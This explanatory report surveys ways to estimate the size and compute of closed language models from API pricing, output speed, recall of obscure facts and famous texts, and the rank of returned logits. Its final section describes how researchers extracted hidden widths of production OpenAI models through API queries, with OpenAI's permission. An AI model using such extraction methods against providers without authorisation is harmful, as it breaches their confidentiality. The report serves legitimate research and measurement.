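Open-weight models can be used to test how closely price follows size. Any company can sell access to them, so one model often has many prices. In early 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, compared what different companies charged. Its report, *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing*, used data from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks AI services, and combined input and output prices into an average weighted at three input tokens per output token.

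The most expensive provider often charged ten times as much as the cheapest for the same model. Llama 3.1 70B cost between $0.20 and $2.90 per million tokens, and Llama 3.1 405B between $0.90 and $9.50. Amazon also charged different prices for two models of the same size, $2.86 for Llama 3 70B and $0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Size predicted price much better among models from one low-cost provider, Deep Infra, where it accounted for 90% of the variation. The lowest price from any provider followed size even more closely. For nine dense models, the lowest price was about $0.03 plus $0.02 for every 10 billion parameters. The fit is probably close because competition pushes the lowest price toward the cost of running the model, though the cheapest providers may have been selling at a loss to win customers.

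Suppose Llama 3.1 70B were a closed model and we used this line to estimate its size. The cheapest provider's price would imply 85 billion parameters, which is close to the actual 70 billion, but the most expensive provider's would imply 1.4 trillion. A closed model usually has few sellers, so we can't tell which end of the range its price is closer to.

MIRI therefore treated the line as giving a maximum size, the largest dense model that a provider could sell at a given price without losing money. This maximum was 2 trillion parameters for GPT-4o and 2.8 trillion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ten and seven times Erdil's estimates. The two analyses are compatible, because MIRI assumed no profit and expected most of its figures to be too high, while Erdil allowed for a markup and also used speed. But the gap shows how much an estimate can depend on the assumed markup. For the original GPT-4, MIRI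 calculated a price of 2, 4.5 or 18 times cost, depending on whose prices it used for comparison, and concluded that the true markup was between 1 and 10 times.

MIRI also looked at five mixture-of-experts models. Three cost as much as a dense model between their active and total sizes, and the other two cost more than expected for a dense model of their total size. Five models are too few to settle the question, but the result fits Erdil's theory that a provider pays to store and read all the parameters while doing arithmetic with only some.

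A larger and more recent study shows how applying a formula from open models to closed ones can go wrong. In *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, a paper for an Italian conference in June 2026, Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti started from a dataset of about 276 models, some of which lacked a published size or price. The correlation between parameter count and input price was 0.45 overall, but rose from 0.38 for models released in 2024 to 0.80 for those from 2026. The power laws they then fitted for each year explained between 45% and 58% of the variation in price.

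Some of the sizes they calculated for closed models are very hard to believe:

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Estimated parameters | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | 1.6 trillion | 230 billion to 12 trillion |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | 74 trillion | 10 to 530 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 11 trillion | 3.5 to 38 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | 46 trillion | 14 to 150 trillion |
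| GPT-5.2 Pro | $21.00 | 145,000 trillion | 20,000 to 1,030,000 trillion |

Premoli and colleagues reject their estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro because no other model in their data was nearly as expensive. Their other estimates also have problems. GPT-5.4 costs more than GPT-5.2 but is estimated at less than a sixth of the size, apparently only because OpenAI released it a few months later and a different year's formula applies. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is 16 times the size of Kimi K3, which came out months afterward. In December 2024, Erdil calculated that a model of about 100 trillion parameters would cost about $3,000 per million output tokens to run. Anthropic charges $25 for Opus 4.6, which is supposedly almost half that size. Newer chips and sparser designs have lowered costs since then, but probably not fifty-fold in fourteen months.

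The cause is largely the shape of the formula. In the data, price rises more slowly than size, so estimated size rises faster than price. The published estimates imply that size grows with the square of the price for 2026 models and roughly with its cube for 2025 models. The formula also counts markup as size. If a closed model's price includes three times the markup of a typical open model, the 2026 formula makes the model look nine times too large, and the 2025 formula makes it look about 27 times too large. Premoli and colleagues suggest using their figures as orders of magnitude, but an unusual profit margin could make even the order of magnitude wrong.

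### What else changes speed and price

Providers can make a model faster or cheaper in several ways that customers can't see, such as storing its weights with fewer bits. For Llama 3 70B, Erdil predicts 83 tokens per second at $0.70 per million tokens with 16-bit weights, 99 at $0.37 with 8-bit weights, and 122 at $0.23 with 4-bit weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 in these predictions raises speed by about half and cuts cost by about two-thirds. Someone who assumes 16-bit weights for a model that uses 4-bit ones will therefore greatly underestimate its size.

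Speculative decoding mostly affects speed. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single step. If the small model predicts four tokens at a time and the large model accepts 80% of them, each reading of the large model's weights yields about three tokens instead of one. The memory-bandwidth limit for 1.8 trillion weights on sixteen H200s would then rise from 43 to almost 130 tokens per second. In Erdil's calculations, speculative decoding raises Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second at about the same cost. Someone who applied the square-root rule without knowing about the speculative decoding would estimate that the model had about 100 billion parameters.

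Output speed also depends on hardware. According to Erdil, each new generation of Nvidia chips raised speed at a given cost by only around 25%, but some hardware changes have a larger effect. Nvidia's GB300 racks join 72 chips that each read 8 TB of memory per second and together hold about 20 TB. On one rack, bandwidth would allow a model with 10 trillion 8-bit parameters, the rumoured size of GPT-6, to produce 58 tokens per second even without speculative decoding. That is faster than the limit for a 1.8-trillion-parameter model on sixteen H200s. A speed that would have been strong evidence against a very large model in 2024 is therefore much weaker evidence now.

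A price can also fall without any change in size. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (Willison, 2025, *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*), a third of the previous Opus price. A smaller model would explain the cut, but so would better chips, more efficient software or a smaller markup, and we can't tell which from the price alone. In May 2026, Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026) of SemiAnalysis described how software and hardware improvements had sharply lowered the cost of producing tokens within a few months.

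Competition seems a more likely explanation for some later cuts. OpenAI charges $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Willison (2026). Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2, and both prices are 80% of what the earlier models cost. Two companies are unlikely to have each reduced their running costs by a fifth and ended up at the same price by coincidence. OpenAI also made a 60% cut to its price for input that it has already processed and stored, so the size of the discount depends on which price is compared.

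Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, puts the price of a million input tokens at $2 for Sonnet 5.5, $4 for Opus 5.5 and $10 for Fable 5.1. Output tokens are priced at exactly five times as much for all three models, although the ratio between the actual costs of processing output and input should vary with a model's design and the length of its requests. Anthropic is probably following a pricing convention, so the output price adds no independent information about size once the input price is known.

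The price of a single model can depend on the length of the request. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles the input price of its GPT-5.6 models for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. Epoch AI also measured how response times grow with request length in the two companies' models, which can help show a model's architecture and not just its size.

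### Whether profit data can narrow the range

If outsiders knew a developer's profit margin on API tokens, they could subtract it from the price to get the cost. Much more information about margins became available in 2026, especially after Anthropic filed documents for its stock market listing, but the figures still cover whole companies or whole services, and they differ widely.

According to the economist Brad DeLong, SemiAnalysis estimated that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from about 38% to over 70% within a year. Margins of 38% and 70% correspond to prices of 1.6 and 3.3 times cost. If Anthropic's prices had stayed the same, an estimator still using the old margin could have overestimated the cost of running its models by a factor of two. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek has claimed a margin of just over 80% for its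 R1 model, which implies a price about five times cost. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private companies, put Anthropic's overall gross margin in the second quarter of 2026 at only about 44%.

Anthropic's accounts give a firmer lower limit on how far its prices exceed its computing costs. According to Sacra, its revenue was 2.08 times its spending on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026 and 1.72 times in the third. This spending covers more than customers' requests, so customers paid, on average, at least 1.7 to 2.1 times the cost of the computing they used.

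The same accounts show that the relation between price and cost can change quickly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the spending for the first half of the year. Subtracting the second quarter leaves about $3.4 billion for the first, when revenue was 1.4 times that spending. The ratio therefore rose from 1.4 to 2.1 and then fell to 1.7 over three quarters. Anthropic blamed the drop mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, reported the jump in costs. These changes in the ratio could have happened without any change in the size of Anthropic's models.

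These figures suggest that a leading developer's API prices in 2026 are probably between 1.7 and 5 times cost. That range is narrower than the 1 to 10 that MIRI gave for GPT-4, but its upper end is still about three times its lower end, and the markup on a particular model could fall outside it.

Claude Opus 5.5's API price can be used to make a rough estimate of its active parameters, and from that its training compute. The input price is better for this than the output price because the cost of processing input depends mainly on active parameters. From Erdil's figures, input for a dense 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights costs about $0.22 per million tokens on H100s, if the chips achieve half of their practical top speed. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens for Opus 5.5. If that price is five times cost, the model would have about 250 billion active parameters. If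 it is 1.7 times cost, the model would have about 750 billion, or 1.5 trillion with 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast.

A model with 250 billion to 1.5 trillion active parameters needs 1.5 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each trillion training tokens. This range assumes that Anthropic earns the same margin on input as on everything else. If it earns more on input and less on output, which is quite possible because it always prices output at five times input, the model is smaller than estimated. If it uses chips that do the same arithmetic more cheaply, the model could be larger.

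Alan D. Thompson, who runs the LifeArchitect website, uses a model's price and abilities together as one of several clues to its size, alongside the developer's supply of training chips and comparisons with open models. Combining clues is sensible if they are independent, but price and ability are not, because a developer can charge more for a better model of any size. A high price and strong benchmark scores may therefore both reflect good training rather than a large number of parameters.

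## Can what a model has memorised reveal how many parameters it has?

A model's price and speed depend on its provider's hardware and profit margin, but the facts it can recall depend mostly on its training and size. Some facts, such as the founding year of a small town, can't be worked out from other facts, so a model that gives the right year without searching the web has either stored it in its parameters or guessed well. Parameters can store only a limited amount of information, so a model that recalls more such facts should, other things being equal, have more parameters.

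### How much a parameter can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. To separate memorising from learning general patterns, they used random data, which a model can reproduce only by storing it. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount each model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, where one bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice.

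*Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives a lower capacity for factual knowledge, about 2 bits per parameter, and only for facts that appear 1,000 times in training. Storing the weights at 8 bits each didn't reduce this capacity, but storing them at 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Recall therefore depends partly on how a provider runs a model.

If a model has stored F facts of b bits each, and each parameter holds c bits, then

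parameters ≥ F × b ÷ c

Storing a year from a span of 1,024 years takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no choices can identify it. If a model can store at most 2 bits per parameter, it would need at least 5 billion parameters to memorise a billion such years.

What a model has memorised gives a valid lower bound on its parameter count, but a very weak one in practice. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that English Wikipedia and textbooks together hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a model with 7 billion parameters could in principle store all of it. Real models of that size store far less, because they also need parameters for grammar, code and everything else they do, and they see most obscure facts only a few times. Even proof that a closed model knew all of Wikipedia would show only that it had at least about 7 billion parameters. For a useful estimate, researchers have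 to compare the model's recall with that of models of known size.

### A test of obscure facts

In April 2026 Bojie Li, chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI, published a method of this kind called Incompressible Knowledge Probes, and later revised it. It uses 1,400 short questions in seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to facts that almost no model can recall. For example, a model has to name the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year the town of Eliot in Maine was founded (1810) in the fifth, and the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill (Canada) in the seventh.

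Li sorted the questions into tiers using six "landmark" models. Five are open-weight models with about 0.5, 7.6, 32, 235 and 1,000 billion parameters, and the sixth is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size is undisclosed. A question went into the third tier if the 32-billion-parameter landmark answered it correctly and the 7.6-billion one didn't. Questions that none of the landmarks answered correctly went into the seventh. Li discarded about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller landmark got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually meant that the question was ambiguous.

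GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about four-fifths of these are in the two easiest tiers, since a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't memorised. Most of the harder questions are among the 557 that Li took from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the 345 that Li wrote about the work of individual computer scientists. The remaining 97 were mostly hand-written. A separate Google model marks the answers, and a model's overall score is the average of its scores on the seven tiers.

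Scores on each tier rise steeply over a certain range of model sizes. Meta's Llama models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters answered 13%, 51% and 81% of the third tier correctly, but 0%, 3% and 22% of the fifth. This is probably because some facts appear thousands of times in training text and others only once or twice, and larger models retain rarer facts. Because the landmarks' sizes grow by multiples, a model has to be several times larger to master one more tier. Each tier makes up a seventh of the total score, so the score rises by a roughly constant amount each time the model's size is multiplied by ten.

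Li's test design partly guarantees this. By design, the smallest landmark model passes one tier and the trillion-parameter one passes five. That is a gain of 57 percentage points over a 2,000-fold increase in size, or about 17 points for each factor of ten. Across all the open-weight models, Li measured a slope of 15.9 points. The stronger evidence is that dozens of models from many developers lie close to the same line, even though they were not used to set the tiers.

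### From a score to a size

Li fitted the line

A = α × log₁₀(N) + β

where A is a model's score as a fraction and N is its total parameters in billions. Turning the formula round gives an estimate for a model of unknown size:

N = 10^((A − β) ÷ α)

In the revised version, Li fitted the line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, which gave α = 0.159 and β = 0.242. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.826. The exponent is (0.826 − 0.242) ÷ 0.159 = 3.67, so N is 10^3.67 billion, or about 4.7 trillion parameters.

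The estimated size grows exponentially with the score, so an error of one extra percentage point makes the estimate 16% larger, and an error of five extra points roughly doubles it.

To test the method, Li removed one open-weight model at a time, refitted the line to the others, and estimated the missing model's size from its score. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimate was within a factor of two of the true size for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. Li's 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2.

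Some individual errors are much larger. The fitted line estimates that DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, has 1.5 trillion. It estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion, has only 181 billion when its reasoning mode is off. Based on these scores alone, Flash would seem about eight times the size of Pro, though it is actually the smaller model.

The test on known models may also make the method look more reliable than it would be for closed ones. Li left out open-weight models that refused unusually often or had lost knowledge in post-training, because they would have distorted the line. With a closed model, an outsider can't easily tell whether a low score comes from one of these problems or from the model being small.

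### How one model's estimate went from 9.7 trillion to 4.7 trillion

In the first version of the paper, Li estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 3.2 to 29 trillion, and the figure spread on social media. Under that version's scoring, which has since changed, a correct answer earned a point, a refusal earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a point.

Two other researchers reran Li's code and found two main problems. One was that the code raised every negative score on a tier to zero, although the paper said that scores could be negative. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which often answer hard questions wrongly instead of declining. The line became flatter as a result, and on a flatter line the same difference in score implies a larger difference in size. Ten extra points implied a model 4.8 times larger on Li's original line, but 2.3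 times larger on the line the two researchers fitted after their corrections.

The other problem was with the questions, 131 of which the two researchers flagged as ambiguous or wrong. Most of these were about computer scientists who share a name with another researcher. Another asked when the University of Oxford was founded, which has no single right answer. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. The two researchers presented this figure as evidence that the method's results depended too much on its details, not as the model's true size. Their 90% interval, from about 260 billion to 8.3 trillion, was wider than Li's.

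Li accepted the criticism, explaining that AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days and that nobody had reviewed them. Li then recalculated the estimate with different penalties for wrong answers, with and without the floor at zero, and with all the open-weight models or only the mixture-of-experts ones. The results for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

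The revised version has no penalty, so no score can fall below zero and the floor makes no difference. Li also dropped 89 doubtful questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The change in questions probably accounts for much of the fall in the estimate, because scoring the original questions without a penalty had given 7.6 trillion.

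| Model | Actual size | First version | Replication | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 113 billion | 145 billion | 83 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 589 billion | 564 billion | 642 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.04 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 680 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| GPT-5 | undisclosed | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | undisclosed | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

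Testing the three versions on models of known size doesn't show which one to trust. The replication is the most accurate on the three models in the table, with every estimate within a factor of 1.6 of the true size, but its line fits the full set of open-weight models less closely than either of Li's lines. The three versions give fairly similar estimates for DeepSeek-V3, but their estimates for GPT-5.5 differ by more than a factor of six.

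Li argues for dropping the penalty because that leaves an estimator fewer settings to adjust. This is sensible, but with a penalty of a quarter of a point and no floor, the revised questions fit the open-weight models slightly better, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 is 3.0 trillion parameters. The published interval of 3.2 times either way allows for the scatter of models around one line but not for the choice between several reasonable lines, so the real uncertainty is greater.

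The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also outside the range of the data. The largest model Li used to fit the line has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a third of the estimate, and the only others with at least 1 trillion are versions of Moonshot's Kimi K2. A developer might also have trained its model on text unusually dense with facts, which would make the model look larger than it is.

Some of Li's findings held up. Models with more parameters do recall more obscure facts, and among 96 open-weight models released between September 2023 and April 2026, newer models did not recall noticeably more than older ones of the same size. The two researchers tested this in several ways and got the same result each time. If newer models did recall more, a line fitted to older models would overestimate the size of newer ones. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rise by about two points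 a month for models of a given size, so an estimator can't use them in the same way.

Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base of 3 trillion parameters, which allows a rough check on estimates for closed models. Artificial Analysis (2025) took this to mean total parameters, and suggested that the model's size might explain why Grok 4 had come first for accuracy on the firm's own test of factual knowledge. Li's revised line gives an estimate of about 2.0 trillion for both models, two-thirds of Musk's figure, and about 620 billion for the original GPT-4, roughly a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion. Both estimates are within a factor of 3.2 of the reported sizes, GPT-4's only narrowly, and both are too low if those sizes are right.

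Grok 5 is unlikely to offer a useful further test. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that it would be twice the size of Grok 4, but on Li's line, doubling a model's size adds only 4.8 points to its score. A change in how often the model refuses to answer can easily change the score by more than that.

### Refusals and lucky guesses

A model that declines to answer a question gets no credit, even if it has stored the fact. Anthropic's Claude Opus models show how much this can matter. The table gives their results on the fifth tier and their total sizes, as estimated from their overall scores using Li's revised line.

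| Model | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Implied size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, reasoning off | 25% | 1% | 74% | 100 billion |
| Opus 4.1, reasoning on | 71% | 6% | 23% | 840 billion |
| Opus 4.6, reasoning off | 77% | 7% | 16% | 1.3 trillion |
| Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 59% | 5% | 36% | 540 billion |
| Opus 4.8, reasoning off | 41% | 4% | 55% | 235 billion |

In the last three rows, the estimated size of Anthropic's Opus models falls by more than four-fifths in two releases. A growing tendency to decline questions is a more natural explanation than a real cut in size, since refusals more than tripled while wrong answers stayed rare. But these figures can't rule out a real cut, because a smaller model that had memorised fewer facts and declined the questions it couldn't answer would give the same pattern.

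Anthropic could have changed the model's size, because Opus 4.7 seems to have come from a new training run. Li compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to the hardest questions. Models built on the same base often make the same mistake, while models from different developers almost never do. On the 15 questions that both Opus 4.6 and 4.7 got wrong, their answers never matched. Fifteen questions are too few to be sure, but they leave open the possibility that Opus 4.7 is smaller.

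Opus 4.1 is better evidence of refusal bias, because turning reasoning on raises its estimated size from 100 billion to 840 billion parameters without changing its actual size. Reasoning may help the model retrieve some facts, but Li found that across many models, it usually adds only about two points, compared with 15 for Opus 4.1. Refusals probably explain most of the difference.

Penalising wrong answers partly corrects this bias by lowering the scores of models that guess, which makes cautious models look larger by comparison. A two-point penalty raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 540 billion to 1.5 trillion parameters and lowers the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost always attempts an answer, from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. GPT-4.1 then looks slightly smaller than Opus 4.7 instead of four times its size.

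Guessing can therefore make a model look larger than it is. SmolLM2 360M, an open-weight model with only 360 million parameters, scored 18% on the hardest tier, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10%. The smaller model almost certainly hasn't stored more obscure facts than Opus, so its correct answers were presumably lucky guesses or marking errors. Li describes the estimates for models that often refuse to answer as lower bounds. By the same reasoning, estimates for models that rarely refuse may be too high.

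### Famous texts instead of obscure facts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it has memorised texts that nearly every developer's training data contains, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the United States Constitution. The method gives a model a few words from one of these texts and asks for the next word, instead of asking factual questions. Larger models predict that word correctly more often.

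Nikolić used 37 well-known texts and fragments of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. For each text and length, Nikolić tested 100 random positions with five wordings of the request, and counted a position as correct if any of the five attempts gave the right word. Models also had to complete passages from four obscure recent works, so that their general skill at predicting text could be subtracted. Testing one model took 123,000 requests and produced 444 accuracy figures, half of them with that skill subtracted.

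A standard statistical technique, principal component analysis, then reduces the 444 figures to a single score, z, which captures as much as possible of the difference between models. Using 19 dense open-weight models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, Nikolić fitted

size in billions ≈ 41.2 × e^(0.62 × z)

When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the other 18, every estimate was within a factor of two, including those for Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, two versions of Llama 3.1 405B that another developer had retrained. Li's revised line gives 22 and 58 billion parameters for these two models. Text completion seems much less sensitive to whatever lowered their scores on factual questions.

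The method assumes that all the models have seen the famous texts about equally often. Nobody outside the companies can check this directly, but the models agree closely on which of these texts are easiest to complete, which is reasonable evidence for it. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.91 for the famous texts, compared with 0.43 for the obscure works.

Nikolić also compared models in pairs. If two models had memorised the texts equally well, each should do better on about half of them, so a consistent lead across the 37 texts suggests that the leading model is larger. Among the dense models, when this test identified one model as larger, it was correct about 91% of the time.

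Nikolić uses these two methods to set a lower bound on an unknown model's size. The bound is either half the estimate from z or the size of the largest dense model that the unknown model clearly beats, whichever is higher. It is meant for total parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each word, so Nikolić argues that it shouldn't memorise more than a dense model with the same total.

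Nikolić tested the method on 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models, and reports that every bound was valid, at between 11% and 86% of the model's true size. The 86% figure is probably a mistake. It is for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B, which Nikolić lists at 176 billion parameters (eight times 22 billion). But Microsoft built that model on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, which has 141 billion parameters because its experts share some layers. The bound of 151 billion is therefore about 7% too high. The other 15 bounds are valid, and range from 11% to 60% of the true size.

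For closed models, the bounds include:

| Model | Estimate from z | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 866 billion | 433 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 572 billion | 405 billion |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 638 billion | 405 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4.1 | 122 billion | 111 billion |
| GPT-4o | 139 billion | 111 billion |

Claude Sonnet 4 is further evidence of refusal bias. It declined 84% of the questions in Li's fifth tier, and with reasoning off, Li's revised line puts it at only 49 billion parameters. If Nikolić's bound is right, that is at least eight times too low. The two methods also show opposite trends in the size of Anthropic's smaller Haiku model between versions 3.5 and 4.5. Nikolić's lower bound rises from 35 to 49 billion parameters, while Li's estimate falls from about 78 to 28 billion.

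Nikolić suggests that OpenAI may have stopped increasing the size of its models, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all got the same lower bound of 111 billion parameters. This is weak evidence. The bounds match because all three models clearly beat Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, and none clearly beat the next larger dense model, which has 124 billion. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro got the same bound, although it has 1 trillion parameters. OpenAI's models could therefore be many times larger than their bounds, and could differ greatly in size. GPT-4o's bound is also consistent with Erdil's estimate of 200 billion.

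Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash also have matching bounds, because the largest dense models available for comparison have 405 billion parameters. A model's bound can be higher only if half of its estimate from z is higher, as it was for Opus 4.6.

The method also works only if the user can turn reasoning off, since a model that reasons first may do better than its memory alone would allow. This rules out OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro models. To avoid copyright disputes, developers may also train their models not to reproduce books, which would make the models look smaller than they are.

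### From total to active parameters

Both methods estimate a model's total parameters, but training compute depends on the parameters active for each token. The two numbers differ in mixture-of-experts models, whose storage capacity depends mostly on the total. *Physics of Language Models* reports an experiment in which a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its storage capacity was only 1.3 times smaller than that of a dense model with the same total.

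Li's data also support this. Among open-weight mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, and active parameters explain 41%. But the two researchers who checked the first version found that estimates of active parameters were only slightly less accurate, with a median error of a factor of 1.69, compared with 1.49 for total parameters. They attributed this partly to the narrow range of active counts, which are mostly between 10 and 40 billion. Guessing 20 billion every time, without using the scores, would usually be within a factor of two. A closed model with several hundred billion active parameters would be far outside that range.

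Estimating a model's size from what it recalls can miss large differences in training compute. Among open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B has 22 billion active parameters and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 300B has 47 billion, so ERNIE needs more than twice as much training compute per token. Yet the two look about the same size under Nikolić's formula, which gives 90 billion parameters for Qwen3 and 89 billion for ERNIE, and under Li's, which gives 83 billion and 73 billion.

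As with a leaked total, an estimator therefore has to assume an active share. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 397B has 17 billion active parameters, or 4.3% of its total, while ERNIE's share is 15.7%. Both are plausible for a large model. Applying them to Li's estimate of 4.7 trillion total parameters for GPT-5.5 gives:

| Assumed active share | Active parameters | Compute per trillion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
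| 4.3% | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 15.7% | 740 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The choice of share alone changes the compute estimate by a factor of 3.7. With Li's 90% interval included, the estimate ranges from 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens (lowest total, lower share) to 1.4 × 10²⁵ (highest total, higher share), a factor of about 37. These extremes are unlikely, since both guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction, but the model's recall can't rule them out. The model's input price could help narrow the range.

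Nikolić's lower bounds are even weaker when converted to compute, because training compute depends on active parameters rather than total parameters. Claude Opus 4.6's bound of 433 billion total parameters implies at least 433 billion active parameters if the model is dense, but only about 19 billion if 4.3% are active. With 19 billion active parameters, training would take at least 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens, about a quarter of what a dense model with 70 billion parameters needs.

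## Can API outputs reveal a model's architecture?

Price, speed and recall are indirect clues to a model's size. In early 2024, two research teams showed that outsiders could also measure a closed model's width, one part of its architecture, from numbers its API returned. Developers have since restricted those numbers, and most of the newest models don't return them at all.

### Why the scores depend on the width

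A language model turns the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector, where d is the model's width. It multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths of 4,096 to 8,192.

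Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E. Its matrix has a row of two numbers for each token: (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 3). To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the token's row by the matching number in the hidden vector and adds the results.

| Prompt | Hidden vector | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
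| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Third | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

An outsider sees the scores but not the hidden vectors. Every score for the third prompt is twice the first prompt's score plus the second's, so the third row adds no information. The row for any further prompt would also be a combination of the first two. The number of independent rows, called the rank of the table, is therefore 2, the same as the width.

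With a real model, rounding errors keep any row from being an exact combination of the others. Researchers therefore calculate how much each additional dimension contributes to the table and look for where that contribution drops sharply. APIs usually return the logarithms of probabilities instead of raw scores. This shifts all the scores for a prompt by the same amount, which adds at most one to the rank.

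### The widths that two teams found

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on six open-weight models. For five of them, the estimated width was within one dimension of the true width. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose width of 768 was estimated as 757 because the model hardly uses about a dozen of its dimensions.

With OpenAI's permission, they then measured five of its closed models. The older models ada, babbage and babbage-002 had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536, and each measurement cost $1 or $2. Measuring two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the team not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

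Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently tested a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and did publish an estimate of its width. They got a reading between 4,600 and 4,650 from nearly 6,000 sets of scores, but judged the true width to be 4,096 because developers traditionally choose powers of two and any corrupted responses would have raised the reading.

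That is plausible but unproven. The width of babbage-002 isn't a power of two, and a width of 4,608 (36 × 128) would fit the reading even if no responses were corrupted. The choice matters little for size, because a model of width 4,608 with the same number of layers would have only about 27% more parameters.

### From width to parameters

Each layer of a standard dense model has an attention block, with four matrices of d × d numbers, and a feed-forward block, with two matrices of d × 4d numbers. That makes 12d² parameters per layer, so for a model with L layers

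parameters ≈ 12 × L × d²

A transformer has roughly 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding embeddings, so one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has about 6.4 billion. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters, since most known models of that width have about that many. Training a model with 7 billion active parameters takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP per trillion tokens.

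The formula can be checked against the dimensions of 39 open-weight models listed by Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*. The last two models in this selection are mixture-of-experts models:

| Model | Layers | Width | 12 × L × d² | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 40 | 4,096 | 8.1 billion | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |
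| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 6.4 billion | 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 3,584 | 4.3 billion | 7.6 billion | 7.6 billion |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | 2,048 | 1.8 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.8 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 2,048 | 0.8 billion | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion |
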